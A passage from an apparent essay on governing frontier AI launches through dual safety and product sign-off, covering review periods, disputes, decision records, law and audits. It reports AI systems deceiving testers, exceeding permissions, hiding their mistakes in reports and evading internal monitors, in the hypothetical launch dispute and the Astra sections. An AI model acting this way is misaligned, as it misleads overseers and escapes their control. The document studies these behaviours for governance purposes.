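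A company can provide that time with a minimum review period, perhaps ten working days for a new frontier model and two for a significant update, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The period should start when the file is complete, not when the model is ready, so that late testing doesn't use up the signatory's time. It should restart if engineers change the weights. The product side should wait until the period is over to announce a date, or at least keep an approved older version ready, as OpenAI did in 2024.

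A fixed review period will make harmless models wait as long as dangerous ones. The company can reduce this delay by letting the signatory finish early. It should not let anyone else shorten the period, because people are likely to want exceptions most for the launches with the most money at stake.

### Safety reports that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Several outside experts found that the card had too little detail for them to judge the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind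 of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The company replied that it was keeping them.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI have released models without publishing safety documentation at launch. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

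A late public report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since lawyers and security staff may need time to remove sensitive details. Google's explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred people, but Google had opened the experimental version to users of its free app within days. If the company needed three weeks to write six pages of results, the people who approved the release may not have had an adequate written account of the tests.

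With dual sign-off, the file already exists on launch day, so preparing a public version should be quick. The safety signatory can make that version a condition of signing. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A public report lets outsiders spot a missing test while the company can still do something about it.

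### When AI does the review

In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Staff had reviewed new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

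Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues. But according to NPR, the company was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product teams, who are not risk experts and whose managers judge them on launches, would in effect review themselves.

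An AI reviewer can read every test conversation, which no person has time to do, and it doesn't get tired or have a promotion at stake. It may well be better than a rushed employee at reviewing minor changes. The weak point in the process NPR described is the questionnaire. If a team doesn't mention that teenagers will use a feature, the AI system has no basis for flagging risks to teenagers. An automated reviewer should therefore get the code, test records and version history directly, as a human reviewer would.

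An AI system that reviews evidence about itself or a closely related model could also manipulate the results. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers analyse carefully whether those systems have tampered with key evidence. Ordinary errors matter sooner than manipulation. For example, a grader trained on the same user ratings as GPT-4o might have scored its flattering responses highly, as users did.

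#### What the human signature then means

A person who signs after an automated review is mostly vouching for the review system, much as Europe's Qualified Persons vouch for the systems behind a batch of medicine. To do that honestly, the signer needs to know how often the review system misses serious problems. The company can find out by testing the system on cases with planted flaws and having people recheck some of its real decisions.

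The arithmetic for rare faults also applies here. Suppose an AI system clears 900 changes in a year, 18 of them (2%) wrongly. If staff recheck 50 at random, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. Rechecking 150 raises the chance to at least 95%, which is a lot of work but far less than reviewing all 900.

For a new frontier model, the safety signatory should read part of the evidence herself, including some raw conversations that no AI system selected. She might read 100 chosen at random and 100 that a human tester found strange. The form she signs should show which evidence she examined and which she accepted from an automated review. If an incident occurs, "I read the biology results and relied on the AI grader for the rest" will be much more useful to investigators than "approved".

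## When the two signatories disagree

Even with a complete file and enough time to read it, two honest signatories can disagree about whether a model is ready. The safety signatory may think it needs another two weeks of work, while the product signatory thinks it can be released now. If the company has no procedure for resolving this, the more senior or more stubborn signatory will probably win.

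### Does the model ship or wait?

The company should first decide whether a model ships or waits if the two never agree, because this default determines who has to persuade whom. Engineering can get its way by prolonging the discussion until launch day if the default is to ship, and safety can block the release by not responding if the default is to wait.

Waiting is the better default for a new frontier model, because a company can release it later but may not be able to undo the harm from releasing it too soon. To stop the safety side from stalling, the company can name a deputy who takes over if the safety signatory misses a deadline, so that someone is responsible for every hold and has a reason for it.

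If the signatories disagree about an update, it should wait, and the last version they both approved should stay in service. If they disagree about a model that is already on sale, perhaps because someone has found a new jailbreak, the facts behind the original approval have changed, so the safety signatory should be able to suspend the affected feature for a few days while they work through the procedure.

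### One dispute under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to launch an assistant on Thursday that can answer questions and also work unattended on a customer's computer. In 46 of 2,000 test tasks (2.3%), the model exceeded its permissions and left this out of its report. The signatories had agreed on a limit of 1%. The product lead says that most of the 46 cases were trivial and that monitoring will catch the rest. The safety signatory wants two weeks to retrain the model, but would accept a Thursday launch without the unattended mode.

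Under advisory review, she sends her advice to the chief executive, who can still launch the full product on Thursday. He may take the advice, but he also has to consider the launch event.

Under joint approval, nothing launches until both have signed. The product lead can't ship the full version, but he can refuse to sign the narrower question-answering version, because an assistant without its main feature would get poor reviews. Customers would then get nothing, although nobody thinks the narrower version is dangerous.

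If the safety signatory has a veto and the chief executive orders the launch, the chief executive can release anything she hasn't vetoed. If she blocks the unattended mode, for example, the rest launches on Thursday even if the product lead objects.

A veto, though, works only if its holder responds. If she is ill on Wednesday and doesn't reply, the full product launches because nobody has refused. The company can prevent this by requiring her written consent to any release the chief executive orders.

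| What happens | Advisory review | Joint approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| She objects to the full release | The chief executive may launch it anyway | It waits | It waits |
| She accepts a narrower release but the product lead doesn't | The chief executive chooses | Nothing launches | The chief executive can launch the narrower version |
| She doesn't reply | The full version can launch | It waits | It launches, unless the rules require her consent |

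### Written positions that nobody else can edit

By this stage, each signatory should have a written judgement in the file. Once they know they disagree, each should add a note saying what evidence would change their mind and the widest release they could accept today. The safety signatory might write that she will approve the unattended mode if the fault appears in fewer than 20 of 2,000 new tasks. The product lead then knows what his engineers have to achieve.

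Google's release of its chatbot Bard shows the risk of letting other people edit these documents. In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it was not ready. According to two people familiar with the process, the reviewers' superior, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google, which was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT, had opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

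Gennai gave a different account. She told the newspaper that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of those debates. Gennai told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business had decided to go ahead.

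Both accounts may be partly true, since reviewers can be wrong and a superior may know things they don't. But a leader who read only the edited document might not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Gennai could have made the same corrections in a signed reply attached to the original. If Google didn't want reviewers to make recommendations about experiments, it should have told them before they started.

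### A deadline for settling the facts

The signatories should then have a short time, perhaps three working days, to find out what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, a test may settle it. In the invented example, engineers could replay the 46 bad cases through the monitoring system in an afternoon. If the monitor stops 40 of them, the rate of bad cases falls to 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%.

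The signatories may still disagree about whether the 1% limit applies to the model alone or to the model with its monitor. Testing can't resolve that, and another week of meetings probably won't either. They should escalate only that question, not the points they have already settled.

### Looking for a narrower release

While they check the facts, the signatories should look for a release that both could accept. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if the Safety Advisory Group finds a model's safeguards insufficient, it recommends different release conditions or better safeguards. It can also ask for more testing. The framework doesn't list recommending outright against release as an option. This encourages the group to be constructive, but advisers should also be able to say when no set of conditions is good enough.

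OpenAI released its first Astra model through a compromise of this kind on 3 September 2026, after the August delay. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered higher risk, and added monitoring that could stop a task partway through.

Such restrictions also inconvenience harmless customers. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, simply stops.

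In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the whole Claude Mythos model to a limited preview for approved organisations instead of releasing it to the public. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A limited preview of a model that is good at hacking can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

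#### When a restricted release is not enough

Choosing customers carefully works best when the danger comes from what they might do, and helps much less when the model itself exceeds its instructions. A trustworthy hospital can still lose patient records because an assistant deleted files it had no permission to touch. For that kind of fault, the company has to restrict what the model can do, for example by removing its network access or requiring a person to approve each important action.

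The risk of a leak also grows with the number of customers. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 10% with 10 organisations and about 40% with 50. The product side will want its biggest customers on the list, so the safety signatory should approve the criteria for joining and any increase in numbers. The preview should also have an end date, or it could slowly turn into a general release that nobody approved.

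### Taking the dispute to directors

If no compromise works, the dispute should go to the body outside management that can lift a refusal, such as a board safety committee. The chief executive is a poor choice to settle a serious dispute because he is also responsible for revenue. At Anthropic, he is one of the two signatories, so he would be deciding a dispute in which he is a party.

Both signatories should attend the directors' meeting, and each should present their own argument, so that no objection gets lost on the way to the top, as the engineers' objections did before the Challenger launch. The directors should have the original written positions and the test records, and an outside technical adviser who already has access to those documents.

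Most directors can't judge in an afternoon whether a model is safe, but they can answer narrower questions, such as whether the product side has met the standard it agreed to and, if not, whether there is a good reason for an exception. They should have the authority to uphold the refusal, lift it or order one additional, specific test.

| Step | Time allowed | If someone misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
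| The signatories exchange written positions | 1 working day | A named deputy writes the missing one |
| They test disputed facts and look for a narrower release | 3 working days | The dispute goes to the committee as it stands |
| The committee hears both and decides | 5 working days | The refusal stands |
| The full board receives the decision and reasons | 1 working day before launch | The launch waits |

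These time limits are a judgement, but the whole procedure takes at most two weeks, plus the time for any extra test the committee orders. That delay may frustrate a product team, but it is too short to be called an indefinite veto.

#### Reasons and notice to the board

The committee's written decision should answer the losing side's main point with a reason that someone can check six months later. "We accept a rate of 0.3% because the monitor stopped 40 of the 46 bad cases" gives such a reason, unlike "On balance we are comfortable with the risk." The signatory who lost should be able to read the decision before the launch and attach a reply.

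The full board should also receive it before the launch, since directors can do little about a decision they learn of afterwards. Telling staff also helps. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who rejects that recommendation therefore knows that colleagues may find out.

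### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that tests had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model also failed to tell people what it had or hadn't done.

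Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Signatories can easily disagree about this trade-off. If an agent can't open a file and finds another way in, a product lead may call this persistence while a safety lead calls it unauthorised access. They need to agree on examples of both before they see the results.

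It is unclear who decided to delay the release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. Under the framework OpenAI was using at the start of that month, the chief executive or someone he designated would have made the decision, and the board's safety committee could have halted the release. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the time, so he may have needed little persuading. The case is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

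The hold hurt OpenAI, but the company could bear it. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The same decision would have been much harder for a company with nothing else to sell.

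#### Compared with what?

OpenAI had released the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, despite a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. It did better than Sol on other measures, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

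On the day OpenAI confirmed the hold on GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often showed signs of detecting the simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

The signatories could settle disputes with a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one, but they would need to agree which measures may get worse and by how much. Without such exceptions, the rule would have blocked GPT-6.1 for deception, but also GPT-6 for being harder to monitor. A model can also beat its predecessor and still be unacceptable, if the predecessor was worse than anyone realised.

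#### Should a company make this decision alone?

Writing in Transformer, an AI policy publication, Jackson (2026) praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. He pointed to the company's failures to contain its models and its delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argued that every developer has a financial reason to release the best model on the market, and that rivals might use OpenAI's delay to catch up. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

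Jackson is right that an internal veto can't restrain a competitor that doesn't have one. A government reviewer could, but it would still depend heavily on the developer's evidence and on insiders willing to point out problems. Axios reported that in August, companies that had seen the US government's plans for checking models still had questions about who would do the reviews and how long they would take. A company can stop its own launch the same day, so it needs a working internal procedure even if a government also has a say.

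### Holding a model back but still using it

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

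"Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or half the company, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the view was. Whatever the number, if the safety signatory refuses a public launch because a model keeps exceeding its permissions, giving it to 3,000 engineers instead still exposes the company to the same fault.

Every refusal should specify what happens to the model inside the company. The signatory who refuses might let testing continue in isolation, limit internal use or stop it altogether. During the August hold on Astra, OpenAI left many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving the safety and alignment work. That priority makes sense because researchers trying to fix a model need to run it.

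### When a rival has already released

Suppose the safety signatory has refused a launch because the model hides its mistakes, and the next morning a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The product lead will want to reopen the decision. The competitor's launch may affect how much danger the company's own model would add, but it is not evidence that the model has stopped hiding its mistakes.

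Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for when another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that this has happened and first judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Its framework doesn't set up a special approval for this, so the chief executive presumably decides, as usual.

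Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a stronger check on who decides, but the company doesn't commit to keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's in such a case.

#### Does a second unsafe model add much risk?

The case for these clauses is that attackers who can already use a rival's unsafe model gain little from a second one. That depends on whether the two models have the same weaknesses. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 70% of attempts to get help with an attack, and the company's stop 95%. If the failures are independent, someone who tries both models succeeds 33.5% of the time (1 − 0.70 × 0.95). If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, that rises to 51% (1 − 0.70 × 0.70).

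If the two models always fail on the same requests, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time with or without the second model. In practice, their failures probably overlap only partly. A company can measure the overlap by testing jailbreaks that work on the rival's model against its own model, and vice versa. Nobody should accept the claim that "the danger is already out there" without that test.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is weaker than it sounds, since a drop from 95% to 71% would satisfy it in this example. The limit on weakening safeguards must therefore come mostly from the condition about overall risk, which relies on the kind of judgement that launch pressure distorts.

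Companies also respond less firmly when a rival's safeguards are better than when they are worse. If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a release. It makes firmer promises to delay only for models that can automate AI research.

A shared standard would remove some of the pressure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a starting point for such a standard. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit. The proposal does not specify where the limit lies or how to pass the first check. Until developers agree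 on a standard of this kind, any use of a competitor clause should require approval from directors outside management. Each use should also expire after a fixed time, because the rival may repair its safeguards within weeks.

### A veto or an override with reasons

Some companies may prefer to let the chief executive override the safety signatory, provided he explains why in writing. This avoids deadlock and may also make the signatory more willing to raise moderate concerns, since the chief executive can weigh them and still proceed. If her refusal would cancel the launch, she might save it for extreme cases.

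In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, to patients who could no longer walk. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for biological medicines, overruled his own reviewers to do this, and the FDA published his memo and their objections. In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment, and the agency later withdrew approval for that group. The deaths don't prove that the reviewers foresaw the danger, because they had objected mainly to the weak evidence that the drug worked. Anyone can read both arguments and see who made the decision, which nobody outside Google can do for Bard.

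Having to give reasons is a fairly weak restraint, though. British listed companies must either comply with a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of them in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010) and found that they often gave standard explanations for departing from the code. A chief executive close to a launch can likewise quickly write a generic paragraph about "careful consideration of all the risks".

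The choice also depends on how well the chief executive can tell correct refusals from mistaken ones. Suppose the safety signatory refuses ten launches, and six of the models are dangerous. A final veto stops all six and delays four harmless models. Now suppose the chief executive can override her and is a fairly good judge, so he reverses three of the four mistaken refusals but also two of the six correct ones. The company avoids three needless delays and releases two dangerous models. If each delay costs $20 million, the override is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than $30 million of harm on average.

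Overriding the safety signatory's refusal, with an explanation, is therefore reasonable for problems the company can quickly reverse, such as an irritating change in a chatbot's personality. For risks of mass casualties, large cyberattacks or a release of model weights, the refusal should stand unless directors outside management lift it. In either case, whoever overrules the safety signatory should have to write out the reasons in full before the launch, while a weak explanation can still change the decision.

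## Who answers for a release, and how the process is audited

In August 2025 Reuters obtained the 200-plus-page rulebook that told Meta's staff and contractors how the company's chatbots could behave. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, republished from Reuters).

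Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which banned sexualised content about children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. In a fuller statement published by Fox News, the company said the document's hundreds of examples and notes came from "teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios".

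With so many approvals, it is hard to say who was accountable. The lawyers may have checked only whether the rules were legal, and the engineers only whether they could build a chatbot that followed them. If the passages were mistakes, as Meta says, then either the approvers missed them or somebody added them after the approval. Different people would be at fault in each case, and nothing Meta has published shows which one happened.

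A company with good records could quickly answer the questions in two letters sent from the US Senate within a week of each other. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on crime, demanded every draft of Meta's rules, along with documents showing "who decided, when, why, who was notified" when the company changed them. The second letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) asked which "individuals or teams needed to sign off".

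In January 2026, a New Mexico court published internal Meta messages about companion chatbots the company had released two years earlier. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the head of child safety policy, who doubted that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was "advisable or defensible". Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block it. Another employee wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

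New Mexico argued that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected his safety staff's advice. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and said that even these showed him asking for explicit chatbots to be kept from younger users. The filing cites no message or memo written by Zuckerberg. His decisions are recorded only in other people's accounts, so each side can quote a passage that supports its position. A signed record from early 2024 would probably have settled what he decided.

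The lawsuit covered much more than chatbots. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026. In August, they wrote, the judge added $567 million and told the company to restrict its chatbots for children in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal. Both penalties fall on the company, so its shareholders would pay for them regardless of who approved the rules.

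### What a decision record has to hold

The release file holds the evidence about a model. The decision record can be much shorter, perhaps two pages, because it is meant to link particular people to that evidence and to what they decided.

| Entry | Too vague to trace | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Approved by Legal, Policy and Engineering" | Each signatory, the time they signed and what they were vouching for |
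| Evidence seen | "Reviewed the safety tests" | "Read the jailbreak results and 60 raw conversations; relied on the cyber team for the rest" |
| Reasons | "Risk is acceptable" | "4 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, against a limit of 10" |
| Conditions | "Continue to monitor" | "The safeguards lead extends the classifier to Hindi by 30 June, or Hindi access ends" |
| Dissent | "The team discussed concerns" | The objection in the critic's words, the reply, and whether the critic still objects |

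The first row matters most in a case like Meta's. An investigator can't question a department, and its staff will have changed by the time anyone asks. The entry also has to specify what each signature covers. A lawyer may confirm only that a release is legal, but a reader who sees "Legal" on a list of approvals may well assume that the lawyer also judged it safe.

The record should identify the exact version the signatories approved. The system that stores the record should timestamp each entry and keep the earlier wording when someone corrects it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the approvers missed an error or it was introduced after they signed.

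Holds and narrowed releases also need a record, even when they were decided informally. If a product lead drops a feature after a ten-minute call with the safety signatory, one of them should log it. Companies often skip this because nothing launched, and then have little evidence that the safety function changed anything.

Without a formal record of a release decision, outsiders will reconstruct it from whatever staff typed when they were angry or in a hurry. Hawley told Meta to preserve emails, text messages and even personal devices that staff had used for work, and New Mexico built its filing from chats between employees. A company's lawyers may still object that candid records will help the other side in court, and they have a point, since people who expect a judge to read their words tend to hedge. The company can keep legal advice in a separate document and limit the record to facts,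 reasons and objections.

### What the law asks for in December 2026

The laws below require companies to allocate responsibility, publish how they govern themselves or keep their directors informed. None requires two signatures on an AI release, but each can give a dual sign-off rule some extra force.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

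Under the code, companies should assign four responsibilities. The board or one of its committees oversees how the company manages severe risks. Executives who run the main business, such as the head of research or product, own those risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work, and cannot also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that these arrangements are working.

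The code's arrangement is very close to dual sign-off, since one person is responsible for the risk and another checks. But the code doesn't give the second person the power to refuse a release, so a company with only advisory review could comply. The ban on the monitoring executive running research could be awkward for Anthropic. If Jared Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and the company counts the RSO as its monitoring executive, his other job as chief science officer is hard to reconcile with the rule. Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to somebody else.

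#### California

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which governance practices ensure that staff follow the process. The company doesn't have to name the people who make the deployment decision.

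The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that writes dual sign-off into its framework therefore makes it a legal duty, but can easily avoid this by keeping the rule in another document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is voluntary, and according to a footnote, the company handles SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks. A launch without the RSO's approval would breach the policy, but it would breach SB 53 only if the company's SB 53 framework contains the same rule.

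Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections clearly cover a safety signatory but may not cover a product engineer, although California's general whistleblower law might.

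SB 53 limits this protection a good deal by defining "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone at Meta who had reported the chatbot rules would probably have needed protection under a different law. A company that wants warnings about smaller harms has to promise protection itself.

Congress has been considering several bills on frontier AI. None had become law by early December 2026, so a company can use them as a guide to what may come but can't cite them as the source of a legal duty or as a defence.

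#### Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts require directors to oversee risk. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision and later cases, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings.

Shareholders seldom win these cases, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. Some of the exceptions involve safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed in 2019, partly because the board had no committee for food safety and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's directors settled it for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

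The courts drew conclusions from what the minutes left out, so directors have a personal reason to make sure that safety disputes reach them in writing. Since 2025, Delaware has also mostly limited shareholders' inspections of company records to formal board materials, so shareholders may never see a decision record that goes no higher than the chief executive.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to the part of the company they run, and must report serious warning signs upwards. A head of safety who is an officer might therefore be personally liable for deliberately staying silent about test results they know are false.

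This law is still a weak tool for judging releases. It protects the company and its shareholders, so the Boeing settlement went to Boeing and not to the families of the dead. Courts are also much more willing to apply it when a company breaks the law than when it makes a legal but risky business decision. SB 53 may narrow that gap, because a board that ignores breaches of the company's published framework is now ignoring breaches of the law.

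### How Britain made bankers answer by name

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because responsibility for each failure was spread over so many committees. Since 2016, banks have had to assign every important responsibility to a named senior manager, who must be approved by regulators and have a written statement of what they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

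TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018 was much like a software release. The bank moved the accounts of about 5 million customers, and many of them then had trouble using their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the new system. An AI signatory takes the same kind of risk by relying on the team that built the classifiers to say they are ready.

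In another case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. He kept his job at the time, but the penalty showed other senior managers that they could be fined for a similar search.

The evidence on the regime as a whole is weaker. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have good reason to tell their regulator its rules work, and nobody could compare them with similar British banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined few people under it. In 2025 the government proposed to cut the regime's administrative burden, partly because firms complained about slow approvals and paperwork, but kept the principle of named responsibility.

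AI developers could copy the written statements without waiting for a regulator, although they couldn't copy a regulator's power to fine the chief executive. The head of product might answer for whether the release file is accurate and complete, the head of safety for the quality of the review, and the chief executive for the decision to ship. The reasonable-steps standard would also suit developers, because a signatory can work carefully and still approve a model that later causes harm.

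### An internal auditor for the board

In a later article, Schuett argues that frontier AI developers need internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, to check whether their risk management works as managers believe it does. He thinks internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

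He also lists the drawbacks: audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and an audit's success depends on whether the auditors are good enough to notice a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI because an accountant can see that a signature is missing but may not see that a hacking test gave the model too little time.

Most large companies have internal auditors for their finances. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

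For dual sign-off, the auditor could follow a few releases each quarter from start to finish. She would compare the time of the last test result with the times of the signatures, check that the released version matches the version in the file, and ask critics whether the record reports their objections fairly. If one record in ten has a serious defect, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The auditor shouldn't sign releases herself, because she would then be auditing her own decisions.

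### What Anthropic's checks found

Anthropic published the results of its first compliance review in October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports "a small number of instances" in which the company fell short of the policy's full requirements, and the log of revisions lists four.

Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. They had replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating it, though the change may have required an update. Some tests had left out the basic techniques mentioned earlier. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up before the next round.

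Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had improved the tests and that the replacement tasks were more accurate than the originals. That may well be right, but the company was judging itself. In three of the four cases, part of its response was to change or clarify the policy. An auditor should look closely at this pattern, because a company can appear compliant by rewriting the rules it breaks. Anthropic's explanations in these cases were specific enough for outsiders to challenge.

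The lapses also show that some faults are much easier to find than others. Anyone can see from the dates that a test was three days late, but it takes an expert to see that a test underestimates what the model can do. The second fault matters far more to a signatory.

#### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed a more serious gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. From May 2025 until April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had some 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

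Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and deliberate safety testing explained all but 62 of the others. This is fairly reassuring, although an automated search could have missed some high-risk transcripts.

A paperwork review would probably not have found this. Both signatories could have approved each model on time, with a complete file showing that the classifiers worked for customers. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to list every route people use to reach a model and send harmless test requests through each one. Dual sign-off needs this kind of audit because the signatories approve a description of the safeguards, and only testing the live system can confirm that the description is true.

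### Outside reviewers and staff reports

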